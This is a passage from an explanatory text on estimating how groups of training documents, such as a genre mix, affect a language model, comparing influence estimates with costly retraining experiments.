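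The totals would still need checking, because *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data. Sindlinger and colleagues add that the approach can miss the effects of groups of documents. This is a serious weakness here because a genre mix is a property of a group. Removing a million manuals from a corpus might change a lot, even if removing any one of them would change almost nothing.

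The reliable check is to retrain the model without the documents. This took about 5,700 GPU hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, which is nearly twice what Oepen and colleagues needed to pretrain a 2-billion-parameter model. Researchers who want to know the effect of a whole genre may therefore be better off training the four models.
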